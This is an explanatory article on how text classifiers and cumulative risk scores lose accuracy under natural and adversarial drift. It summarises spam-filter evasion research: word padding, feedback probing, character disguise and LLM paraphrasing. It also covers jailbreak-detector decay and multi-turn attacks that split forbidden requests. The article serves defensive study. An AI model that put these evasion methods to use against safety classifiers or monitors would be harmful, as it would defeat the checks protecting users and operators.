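# Adversarial drift in text classifiers and the long-run reliability of cumulative risk scores

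## What are adversarial drift and a cumulative risk score?

A text classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as spam. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and social platforms, payment firms and companies that run AI models use them to look for abuse, fraud and misuse. People whose messages a classifier blocks often change their wording until the messages get through. Researchers call this change in wording adversarial drift, and it makes the classifier less accurate because the classifier learned from the older wording. Many operators also add up a classifier's scores over a whole conversation or account to get a cumulative risk score, whose reliability depends on the individual scores.

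### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose an email provider handles 10,000 emails a day, 200 of them spam. Its classifier gives every message a score between 0 and 1. (A message here means any single piece of text that a classifier scores, such as an email, a post, a chat turn or a prompt.) An email about an unclaimed prize gets 0.96, and a colleague's note about lunch gets 0.02. The scores have no effect until the provider picks a threshold, say 0.8, and sends everything above it to the junk folder.

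The filter sends 180 of the 200 spam emails to the junk folder, so its detection rate, the share of harmful items it flags, is 90%, and its false negative rate is 10%. It also junks 98 of the 9,800 harmless emails, a false positive rate of 1%. A lower threshold would raise both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

Prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, is 2% in this example. It plays no part in either rate, yet it largely settles what a flag is worth. The junk folder receives 278 emails a day and 180 of them are spam, or 65%. If the spammers went on holiday and only 20 spam emails arrived, the same filter at the same threshold would catch 18 of them and junk about 100 harmless emails, so that only 15% of the folder would be spam. In terms of odds:

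odds that a flagged item is harmful = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is 90 on both days, but the starting odds fell from about 1 in 49 to about 1 in 499. Most forms of misuse are rarer than spam, so even a filter with low error rates can send reviewers mostly harmless messages.

### Discrimination and calibration

A classifier can be good at discrimination or calibration, which people easily confuse. Discrimination is how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items, whatever the threshold. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match what actually happens. For example, about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 should be harmful. In the table below, three invented filters score the same 400 emails, which fall into four groups of 100.

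| Group of 100 emails | Spam in the group | Score from filter A | Score from filter B | Score from filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Filter A has both properties. Filter B ranks the groups in the same order as filter A, so its discrimination is identical, but its scores are far too high. Filter C gives every email a score of 0.35. It is perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 400 emails are spam, but it is useless for deciding which ones to junk. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Filters A and B both have an AUROC of 0.83, while filter C has 0.5, the same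 as guessing.

Filter B is as good as filter A for junking single emails. If the provider sets the threshold at 0.9 for B instead of the 0.7 it would use for A, the same hundred emails go to the junk folder. But B's scores are misleading when used to measure how strong the evidence of spam is. An email from the first group has a 5% chance of being spam, yet filter B scores it 0.55, which implies that it is more likely spam than not. When B's scores are added up over a month of correspondence, these overestimates accumulate in the total.

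The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues (2015). *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out the calculation as a weighted average. One sorts the items by score into bins of equal width, takes the gap between prediction and outcome in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the items in it. In the general version the gap lies between confidence and accuracy. For classifiers with two classes, *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the form that matters here, with the average predicted probability of harm on one side and the share of harmful items on the other:

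ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ n) × |hₘ − sₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m, n is the total number of items, hₘ is the share of items in the bin that are harmful, and sₘ is the average score of all items in the bin. Filters A and C have an error of zero. For filter B, the gaps are 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and the error is 0.425.

*An Entropic Metric* points out that the expected calibration error depends on how the bins are drawn, and that a few wildly wrong scores may hardly change it. The second weakness is serious when harm is rare. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 messages correctly score 0.01, and the other 100 score 0.90 although only 40 of them are harmful. The expected calibration error is only 0.005, yet the scores an operator would act on are off by 50 percentage points. The maximum calibration error, which uses the worst bin instead of the average, would be 0.50.

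### Kinds of drift

A classifier's error rates and calibration are measured on a particular body of text and may no longer hold if the texts change. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and later use in the joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the input (here the text) and y is its true label.

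*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the kinds of drift with a person who is looking for a flat and uses a classifier to pick relevant articles from a stream of property news. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes, but the same sort of article remains relevant. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text, stays the same. If a crisis leads to more articles about ordinary housing and fewer about holiday homes, the share of relevant articles rises, which is a change in prevalence. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles about holiday homes become the relevant ones. The same text now has a different label, so P(y|x) has changed.

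Researchers use several names for each of these. Moreno-Torres and colleagues propose the terms covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift, and list half a dozen competing terms for the field as a whole. Gama and colleagues found conflicting definitions of "virtual drift", including one in which the decision boundary moves and another in which the target concept is unaffected.

A change in prevalence alone does not change a filter's detection rate, false positive rate or AUROC, because harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. It does spoil calibration, for the same reason that the share of spam in the junk folder fell from 65% to 15%. A change in the inputs does no harm where the classifier has learned the right relation between text and label, but it can do a lot of harm where the new texts are of a kind that was rare in its training data. When the meaning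 of a text changes, both discrimination and calibration can get worse. This last change is also the hardest to notice. The stream of property news looks exactly as it did before the reader bought the house, and only the reader's reactions could reveal that the classifier is now wrong.

### Drift that depends on the classifier

The classifier caused none of the events in the property example. The editor, for instance, did not change style to get past it. Gama and colleagues make this a general assumption of their field, that change comes unexpectedly and nobody can predict it. The assumption is sensible for another of their examples, a worn sensor in a chemical plant.

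*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) argued that in spam, fraud and network intrusion detection, putting a classifier into service causes the data to change. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their emails, and when filter designers caught up, spammers found new disguises. According to the paper, learning methods for ordinary drift let the data change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Adversarial drift is change that occurs because people are trying to avoid a particular classifier's verdict, so a different classifier would have provoked a different change. Natural drift is any change with another cause, such as new slang, a news event or a seasonal sale.

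An operator facing natural drift can retrain the classifier on last month's data and expect next month's data to be roughly similar. This expectation is less safe under adversarial drift, because the update itself gives adversaries a reason to change what they write.

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe adversarial drift as a change in the malicious class only, which depends on what the attacker has learned about the deployed classifier and aims to make that classifier fail. They add that attackers can also target methods for detecting drift, since they have every reason to hide the change as well as the message. They think defenders have an advantage too, because choosing the classifier gives them some influence over the directions in which drift can go. The assumption that only the malicious class changes is an idealisation, since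 a person whose harmless email keeps landing in the junk folder may also reword it.

Sethi and Kantardzic take the term from a 2013 paper by Kantchelian and colleagues, whose definition seems to have been a little wider. *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Baqazi's set of slides on that paper, includes changes that make later evasion easier as well as those that evade the classifier immediately. The wider definition matters if a classifier learns from the messages it receives, because an attacker can then send messages to influence the next version of the classifier.

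Adversarial drift does not fit obviously into any one of the kinds described above. If "invoice attached" occurs in 196 of the provider's 9,800 harmless emails and in 2 of its 200 spam emails, an email with the phrase is spam about 1% of the time, and a well-calibrated filter that used only this phrase would give it a score of 0.01. Spammers notice that such emails get through, and soon 100 of the 200 spam emails contain the phrase. The true probability is now 100 in 296, or 34%, but the filter still returns 0.01. P(y|x) for this phrase has therefore changed, even though prevalence, the harmless emails and the definition of spam have not. For the filter, the effect is the same as if the meaning of the text had changed.

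Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that an adversary can introduce any kind of dataset shift, including the general case in which several parts of the distribution change together. In 2012 they called that general case impossible to solve. This is probably too pessimistic for spam because, as Dalvi and colleagues observe, a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

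### Cumulative risk scores

A cumulative risk score is one number for a conversation, an account or a period, computed from the scores of many messages. Operators want one because a single message often contains too little evidence to act on. Roblox (2025), the gaming platform, gives the example of friendly and supportive chats that take on a different meaning over a longer history, especially between users of different age groups. *SafeDream* (2026), which describes a system for catching attacks on chatbots early, says that when an attack stretches over many turns, the risk score of any one turn is weak and noisy.

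Adding up evidence across messages and acting on the total lets an operator use weak signals without reacting to each of them. Lowering the threshold for single messages would also make weak signals count, but it would flag many harmless users. If the lower threshold has a false positive rate of 5% and errors on different messages are independent, a harmless user who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰), and frequent users are almost certain to get one.

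*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines the conversations that a message-by-message filter misses. Such a conversation meets three conditions: it violates a policy as a whole; every turn, judged alone, scores below the threshold for turns; and some scoring function that also uses earlier turns gives a score that reaches the threshold for conversations. Read literally, the last condition is too easy to meet, since a function that gave everything the maximum score would satisfy it. The definition should also require the function to give harmless conversations low scores, which Mishra and colleagues do measure when they test their own system.

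Their examples also reveal two different reasons why single messages look innocent. Sometimes each message is slightly suspicious and the suspicion mounts up. In other cases a user splits a forbidden request into parts that are individually unremarkable, and the harm lies only in the combination. Simple addition helps with the mounting suspicion. It may do nothing for the split request, where each part could score as low as any harmless question, and there the scorer has to read the parts together. (Mishra and colleagues call one of their patterns "intent drift", meaning a shift of purpose within one conversation, which is a different thing from drift in the texts that a classifier sees over months.)

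Operators choose the unit to suit the harm. Research on jailbreaks usually uses the conversation. A jailbreak is an attempt to make an AI model produce content that its rules forbid, though some datasets count only successful attempts, according to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026). An account covers a person's behaviour across conversations. OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's history of policy violations, sends warnings, and may lead to the loss of the account after repeated misuse. This record is cruder than a sum of scores but serves the same purpose. A period limits how far back the total reaches. According to ROOST, an organisation for open-source safety tools, Roblox's Sentinel system looks for signs of child grooming by accumulating weak signals over a rolling window of a user's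 recent messages, then passes the pattern to a safety team.

A cumulative score can miss earlier risk whichever unit it covers. A conversation total restarts at zero when the user opens a new conversation, an account total restarts when the user registers another account, and a rolling window excludes anything from before the window.

Scoring accounts instead of messages changes what the rates measure. The detection rate becomes the share of harmful accounts that the operator flags, and prevalence becomes the share of accounts that are harmful. This prevalence can be far lower than the share of messages that are harmful if a few accounts send most of the harmful messages. A false positive also does more harm, because it may close a person's account instead of misplacing one email.

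## Why does rewording change a classifier's verdict?

Rewording can change a verdict because a classifier scores a message's wording, while the harm comes from the message's purpose. A linear spam filter, for example, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. In Naive Bayes filters, the standard type in the early 2000s, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in harmless email. If "prize" occurs in 11% of spam emails and 1% of harmless ones, its weight is ln 11, or about 2.4. Words that are more common in harmless email have negative weights.

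### A filter that adds up words

Suppose the email provider described earlier uses a filter of this kind. Every total starts at −3.9, the logarithm of the odds of spam when 2% of emails are spam, and the provider's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a total of 1.4. A spammer sends "Winner! Claim your free prize", and the filter sends it to the junk folder. The spammer then replaces "prize" with "reward" and adds a line about a meeting on Thursday. The totals below use invented weights and leave out words whose weight is close to zero.

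| | Original email | Reworded email |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| "winner" | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| "claim" | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| "free" | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| "prize" | +2.4 | |
| "reward" | | +1.3 |
| "meeting" | | −0.8 |
| "Thursday" | | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **3.4** | **0.9** |

The totals convert back to probabilities of 0.97 and 0.71. The second email reaches the inbox even though it makes the same offer as the first.

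The margin of an email is the distance between its total and the threshold. The original email had a margin of 2.0, and the three changes lowered its total by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6, or 2.5 altogether, which was enough to change the verdict. Geometrically, each email is a point in a space with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, and the decision boundary is the flat surface on which the total is exactly 1.4. Adding "meeting" moves the point towards the surface, whereas adding a word with a weight of zero moves it parallel to the surface, so a spammer could add a thousand such words without changing the verdict.

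A neural network's boundary is curved, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so no fixed list of weights gives each word's effect. A text still has a margin, and some changes reduce it faster than others. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tests neural spam filters against changes to characters, words and sentences, and against whole paragraphs written by AI.

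An email is spam if somebody sent it in bulk to people who did not ask for it, whatever words it contains. A filter gives "prize" a lot of weight because the word was a good predictor of spam in the training data. The weights therefore depend heavily on whose mail the filter was trained on. In February 2004 a user of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that people train on their own mail, complained that his copy had given a spam email full of random words a score of only 1%. Meyer (2004), in *Weird Spam*, replied that his own copy gave the same email 99%. Most of the random words had never occurred in Meyer's mail, and a number of words that he had seen only once, in spam, decided the verdict.

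### The cheapest change that works

Dalvi and colleagues treated rewording as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. Every change to an email has a cost for the spammer, and every spam email that gets through has a value. What they call the gap is the margin of the email, and the gain from a change is the amount it takes off the total. The spammer's problem is then:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: sum of the gains ≥ gap

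They call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. In the example above, the two best changes gain only 1.9, so the spammer needs all three available changes, for a total cost of 3 if each costs 1. If delivery is worth more than 3, the spammer rewords the email. Otherwise the spammer sends it unchanged, and the filter marks it as spam. A large margin can therefore protect a filter even when a successful rewording exists, because the rewording may cost more than delivery is worth. Finding the exact solution is computationally hard in general, but an approximate method took less than 5 milliseconds per email when costs were counted in words.

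A spammer who makes as few changes as possible stops once the email gets past the classifier. The reworded email in the example still scores 0.71, whereas an average email has a 2% chance of being spam. An operator who adds up scores across messages can still use that evidence. A spammer who knows the operator does this has to make more changes to every message to lower its score further.

The filter's best reply is to ask where a text could have come from. The reply replaces the ordinary probability of seeing text x′ in spam with a new one:

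P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every text x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged. An innocent-looking email becomes suspicious if it is the easiest camouflage for many typical spam emails. The filter also classifies a text that looks like obvious spam as harmless if an easy camouflage was available, because a rational spammer would have used it. Dalvi and colleagues observe that this reduces false positives. Read literally, the rule would also let through spam from a spammer who did not bother to change anything.

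They tested both strategies on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. The figures below are for the setting where the penalty for marking a legitimate email as spam is ten times the penalty for missing a spam email.

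| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter that expects changes (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words cut the ordinary filter's detection rate from 80% to zero. The best countermeasure restored the rate almost completely against added text, but only to 66% against synonyms. Neither the ordinary filter nor the countermeasure marked more than two harmless emails as spam in any of these runs.

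The recovery is impressive, but two assumptions favor the filter. The spammer plays the best strategy against the old filter without suspecting that a new one is in use, and the filter's designer knows the penalty the spammer incurs for every change. Another assumption favors the spammer, who is assumed to know all of the filter's weights.

### Finding out what the filter accepts

Real spammers have to guess the weights or discover them. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, argued that guessing would fail because the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail are the names of friends and terms from work, which differ between recipients.

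At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on his own spam filter, POPFile. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports the results. In the first attack, he added random words to a short spam email without any feedback on which versions got through, and only 0.04% of them did. In the second, he included a remote image that revealed whether each email had arrived, and used this feedback to train a second filter on the random words. After 10,000 emails to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam email past that user's filter.

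The attack takes ten thousand emails to get past one recipient's filter, and turning off remote images stops it. Graham-Cumming himself called it impractical. In *spam classification breaker* (2004), a post to a programmers' mailing list, he reported trying an easier method, searching the web for uncommon words that appeared near his own email address. About 40% of them occurred only in his legitimate mail. This worked less well than feedback, but it weakened the argument that spammers cannot know which words mark a recipient's legitimate mail.

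A filter that many people share is a better target, because one list of words works against every user. Lowd and Meek measured how many words such a list must contain in their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression), on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 emails that other users received in the first week of May 2004. Both filters ran at a false positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some emails.

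Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam email had a margin of 1. Adding harmless words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The table gives the number of words needed, using the best source of words in each case.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
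| Random dictionary words | cannot work | cannot work | none |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 | none |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| First useful words found with feedback | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best words found with feedback | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random words to an email made it look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Choosing words by comparing public texts with public spam worked far better and required no access to the filter. A spammer who can get feedback from the filter starts with an email that it only just blocks, then tests which added words get the email through. This cut the list of words to add to a few dozen or fewer.

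Whether the test emails are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek think it is reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary email, with 31% fewer false negatives, but nine well-chosen words were enough to evade it. It put very large weights on some words, which improved its accuracy on ordinary email but also let an attacker change the score more with each of those words. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An operator who picks a classifier by its accuracy on last month's messages could therefore pick the one that is easier to evade.

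Lowd and Meek found that only retraining worked as a defence. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam when the emails were padded with the best words, and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. After they added padded emails to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spam in the second test seems to have drawn on the same word lists as the spam in the retraining data. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can learn a known list. Lowd and Meek hoped, but did not show, that operators would retrain faster than spammers found new lists.

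They also considered giving attackers unreliable feedback by deliberately returning some wrong verdicts. An attacker can average out the errors by sending more test messages, but ordinary users would still have some of their messages misjudged. Withholding feedback is more promising, and Graham-Cumming recommends it for email. This is harder for a chat service that refuses messages immediately, because each refusal reveals the verdict. A penalty based on a month of messages reveals much less about any one of them.

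### What rewording costs the writer

According to Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, a spam writer can get past a Bayesian filter only by using more good words or fewer bad ones. Both methods have drawbacks for the writer, which the unit costs in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments represent only crudely. The writer may lose readers who cannot follow the altered text, or may have to spend so much effort on each recipient that the message reaches fewer people.

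Disguising the characters in a word takes little effort. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, reporting a talk by Graham-Cumming, gives the example of "V1agra", which most people can read but a simple word blocker may miss. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, also shows spammers using web page layout tables to assemble fragments of text, so that the recipient sees an ordinary sentence but the underlying code contains only pieces of it.

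Disguising a suspicious word hides it from a filter, but if the filter recognises the disguise, it counts against the message more than the word would have, because harmless writers have no reason to use one. In *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier*, Graham-Cumming explains that POPFile translated each kind of disguise into an artificial word and gave that word to its filter along with the real ones. This change and better code for reading emails raised POPFile's accuracy above 99.8%. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) describes a similar effect with a language model as the filter. A real phishing email had replaced a letter in "PayPal" with a lookalike from another alphabet, and GPT-4 cited the substitution as a sign of evasion.

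Padding surrounds the sales pitch with other text but leaves it unchanged. *Spam with anti-Bayesian parts* (Vogt, 2004) describes a spam message with two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words. It got past Vogt's filter with a spam probability of 70%, which suggests that the padding had brought it only a little below the threshold. Vogt wondered why the spammers did not copy real prose, which would be harder to spot. Lowd and Meek likewise note that a spammer could hide the words from their lists in plausible paragraphs.

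Padding tailored to the recipient is more effective but, at least in 2004, preparing it cost far more than sending one mailing to millions of addresses. A contributor to the thread *spam classification breaker* had occasionally seen spam attached to a copy of the recipient's own post to a public mailing list. The copy was almost certain to contain words that the recipient's filter scored as legitimate, but the contributor thought this was a poor way to sell anything.

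Synonyms keep a message readable, but a word has only a few of them and they rarely mean quite the same thing. Substituting synonyms also works badly when the writer does not know which words matter to the filter. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) replaced words from a list of more than 750 typical spam terms with milder alternatives. At most 0.4% of the emails then passed SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, synonyms got 85% of spam past the ordinary filter. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the filters and emails differ, but much of the difference is probably because Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer knew the filter's weights.

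Coded vocabulary differs because the new word is connected to the old one only within the group that uses it. Suppose the members of an abusive forum agree to refer to the people they insult by the name of a fruit. Their posts may contain no word that the classifier associates with abuse, and if the operator raises the weight of the fruit's name, harmless posts about recipes will score higher too. Outsiders do not understand the insult, so the code suits a closed group better than a spammer who writes to strangers. It also becomes less useful as more people learn it, since moderators can learn it too.

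Paraphrasing changes whole sentences, so it can remove many bad words at once while the text still reads naturally. Language models have made the most difference here, because paraphrasing used to take a competent writer's time.

### Paraphrase at a fraction of a cent

Josten and Weis also had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase the bodies of spam emails that SpamAssassin had caught. Rephrasing cost about 0.17 cents per email. SpamAssassin passed 9.4% of the rephrased emails when they kept their original headers, which record technical details such as an email's route, and 73.7% when they had only minimal headers.

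The second figure, 73.7%, is 101 of the 137 caught emails that the model rephrased. With minimal headers, SpamAssassin had caught only 189 of 2,091 spam emails before any rewording. The paper reports that 95.8% of the initial emails ended up classed as legitimate, but the filter had already missed nearly all of these in their original wording. The emails were also almost 20 years old. The result with full headers is the better guide to a working filter, and it is still more than twenty times the rate for replacing single words.

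Headers caused the same difficulty two decades earlier. Graham-Cumming mentions a 2004 study in which Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes with 50 common English words. He notes that critics objected to the minimal headers in their test emails. A filter that also uses evidence from outside the text, such as headers, is harder to defeat by rewording alone.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a phishing email for a particular person at $0.002 to $0.004. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 7,700 participants were sent phishing emails, and those that a model had tailored with information from the web drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The study measured how people responded, not how filters did, but together the two papers largely remove the old objection that tailored spam is too expensive and sells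 badly.

Spammers do use these tools. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the security company Barracuda working with university researchers, found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones. Some were reworded variants of the same message. Barracuda thinks attackers are comparing variants to see which get past defences and attract more clicks, which would combine easy rewording with feedback. It inferred this from the emails, and nobody observed the senders making the comparison. The estimate of one half is also based only on malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, and the share among those that escaped detection could be higher or lower. The study's lead author, Hao, gave Columbia Engineering a more modest account, saying that attackers mainly use AI to polish their emails and have kept their strategies.

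Polishing alone may be enough to reduce a message's margin. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails written by language models were more similar to legitimate email than older phishing was. This similarity does not prove that a filter would miss them, because an email can resemble legitimate email overall and still contain the few features that give it away. However, *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier studies in which filters based on fixed rules and keywords performed significantly worse on rephrased email.

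In terms of Dalvi and colleagues' game, a language model lets an attacker make a large change with roughly the effort of a small one, so a wide margin deters fewer attackers than it used to. Defenders can generate paraphrases just as easily and train on them. Attackers also still face obstacles. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 20% to 25% of Josten and Weis's requests, and the newer GPT-4o blocked nearly 95% of them. A paraphrase must also keep whatever the sender needs the recipient to do, such as following a link, and a classifier can still look for that part of the message.

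## How fast do classifiers go out of date, and can they retrain themselves?

The spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek measured how one deliberate rewording affects a filter. They did not measure how long a classifier stays accurate in ordinary use, where most people are not trying to evade it but the subjects they write about keep changing. Researchers test this by training a classifier on messages from one period and running it on messages from later ones. The decline they find ranges from barely measurable over ten months to an apparent loss of a third of detections over three years, and much of it has nothing to do with evasion.

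### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracks jailbreaks of chatbots from February to December 2023. It covers only universal jailbreaks, which combine a reusable text, the exploit, with whatever harmful request the user attaches. The dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers also found 54 jailbreaks in WildChat and relabelled them.

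About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand. The other 3,000 are partly simulated. They use exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The site's data did not include how often people used each exploit, so Piet and colleagues estimated this from the votes, which they recovered from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten exploits at random. Each draw was equally likely to favour the exploits with the most votes, as a novice might, or those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They then attached a different harmful request to each exploit.

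Their detector was a small language model (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) that they fine-tuned on the first month of labelled prompts. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later, the same detector missed 5.5%.

The study's main limitation is its assumption that attackers do not know about the detector, or at least do not write jailbreaks to evade it. The people who posted jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past the chatbots' own safety training. When companies trained their models to refuse known exploits, users moved on to new ones, which happened to be less like the examples the detector was trained on. The rise to 5.5% therefore measures natural drift, or how fast jailbreaks change when nobody is trying to evade the detector. They could change much faster if attackers targeted it.

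The simulation probably also makes drift look slower than it is. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 different exploits, so each appears about 40 times on average. A detector that has learned an exploit therefore keeps encountering it in the simulation, whereas real users may edit what they copy.

Few other datasets could show how fast classifiers go out of date. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cites Piet and colleagues for the claim that detectors degrade over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests statistical alarms for drift by inserting real jailbreaks into a stream at a chosen point, and acknowledges that this change did not occur naturally.

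### How much of the decay is natural?

Newspaper comments show natural drift most clearly. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) uses 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5% of them. They apparently worked without a classifier, so readers had none to evade. Some readers may have worded their comments to get past the moderators, but nearly all of the drift should be natural.

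The F1 score of a classifier trained on the first year of comments fell from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. (The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Before June, the largest month-to-month drop came in March 2020, when commenters began discussing the pandemic. "Corona" appeared more than 3,000 times in the comments of March and April but was absent from the classifier's training data.

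But the fall of 0.18 overstates the effect of old training data. Justen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same number of comments from the whole period, about a third of them from the test months. Its score also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572. The later comments may have been harder to judge, or the older part of its training data may have held it back. The gap between the two classifiers is a better estimate of the effect, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.10 in seven months. The recall of the classifier with old data fell only from 0.661 to 0.605, though recall here seems to be an average over accepted and rejected comments.

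Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into five four-month periods and trained a classifier on each. The classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 when tested on later periods, but little or nothing when tested on earlier ones. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so a classifier trained on comments from 2020 has also learned words from the news stories of 2019.

Other studies of abusive language also show that classifiers can decay quickly. Florio and colleagues (2020), as cited by Justen and colleagues, found that two classifiers of Italian tweets lost 0.23 and 0.28 in F1 over six months. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) attributes most of the decay in its datasets to changes of topic. The effect was larger where researchers had collected messages by keyword search, especially with keywords tied to particular events. Such datasets may exaggerate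 how fast a classifier would decay on a platform's ordinary traffic. *Hatevolution* (2025) adds that earlier work on hate speech over time used either non-neural models or BERT, a language model from 2018, and its relatives. Current language models may decay by a different amount.

Evasion has a longer history in email. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested whether old spam is the main reason a filter goes out of date, using two people's mailboxes that covered eight and eleven months. They trained the filter on a single month, moving further back each time, and always tested it on the most recent month. They could also vary the age of the training spam and legitimate mail separately. If spammers' evasion caused most of the decay, a filter trained on old spam and new legitimate mail should do badly.

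In their first attempt, the researchers combined new spam with legitimate mail that was only a month or two older, and the filter marked a large share of the recent legitimate mail as spam. It had learned to tell new emails from old ones, using traces such as dates, server names and software versions. After the researchers removed these traces, they could mix emails of different ages without causing this problem.

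In the first mailbox, the chance that a random spam email scored lower than a random legitimate one was 0.02% with fresh training data and 0.1% to 0.2% with data six or seven months old. Old legitimate mail did more harm than old spam, and a filter trained on old spam and new legitimate mail worked nearly as well as one trained only on new mail. Most of the decay was therefore natural, since ordinary correspondents do not write to avoid a filter. In the second mailbox, the error rate rose only from 0.015% to 0.025%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. Old spam was somewhat worse than old legitimate mail for much of the period, but the difference was small. Even the changes in spam need not be evasion, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack mention spam campaigns that used the latest American presidential election as bait.

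These errors are small partly because the headers changed more slowly than the text. When the filter used only the body of each email, the error in the first mailbox rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. The researchers suggest that spammers kept rewriting their emails but sent them through the same kind of network. An operator that scores chat messages has little evidence besides the text, so it should expect error rates closer to those of the body-only filter.

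Phishing classifiers appear to go out of date much faster. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained classifiers to recognise phishing links from 75 features of the web address, such as its characters, domain and redirects. The classifiers did not use the text of the message. The table shows the results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

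| Training data | Test data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| 2021 | 2021 | 78.4% | 16.9% |
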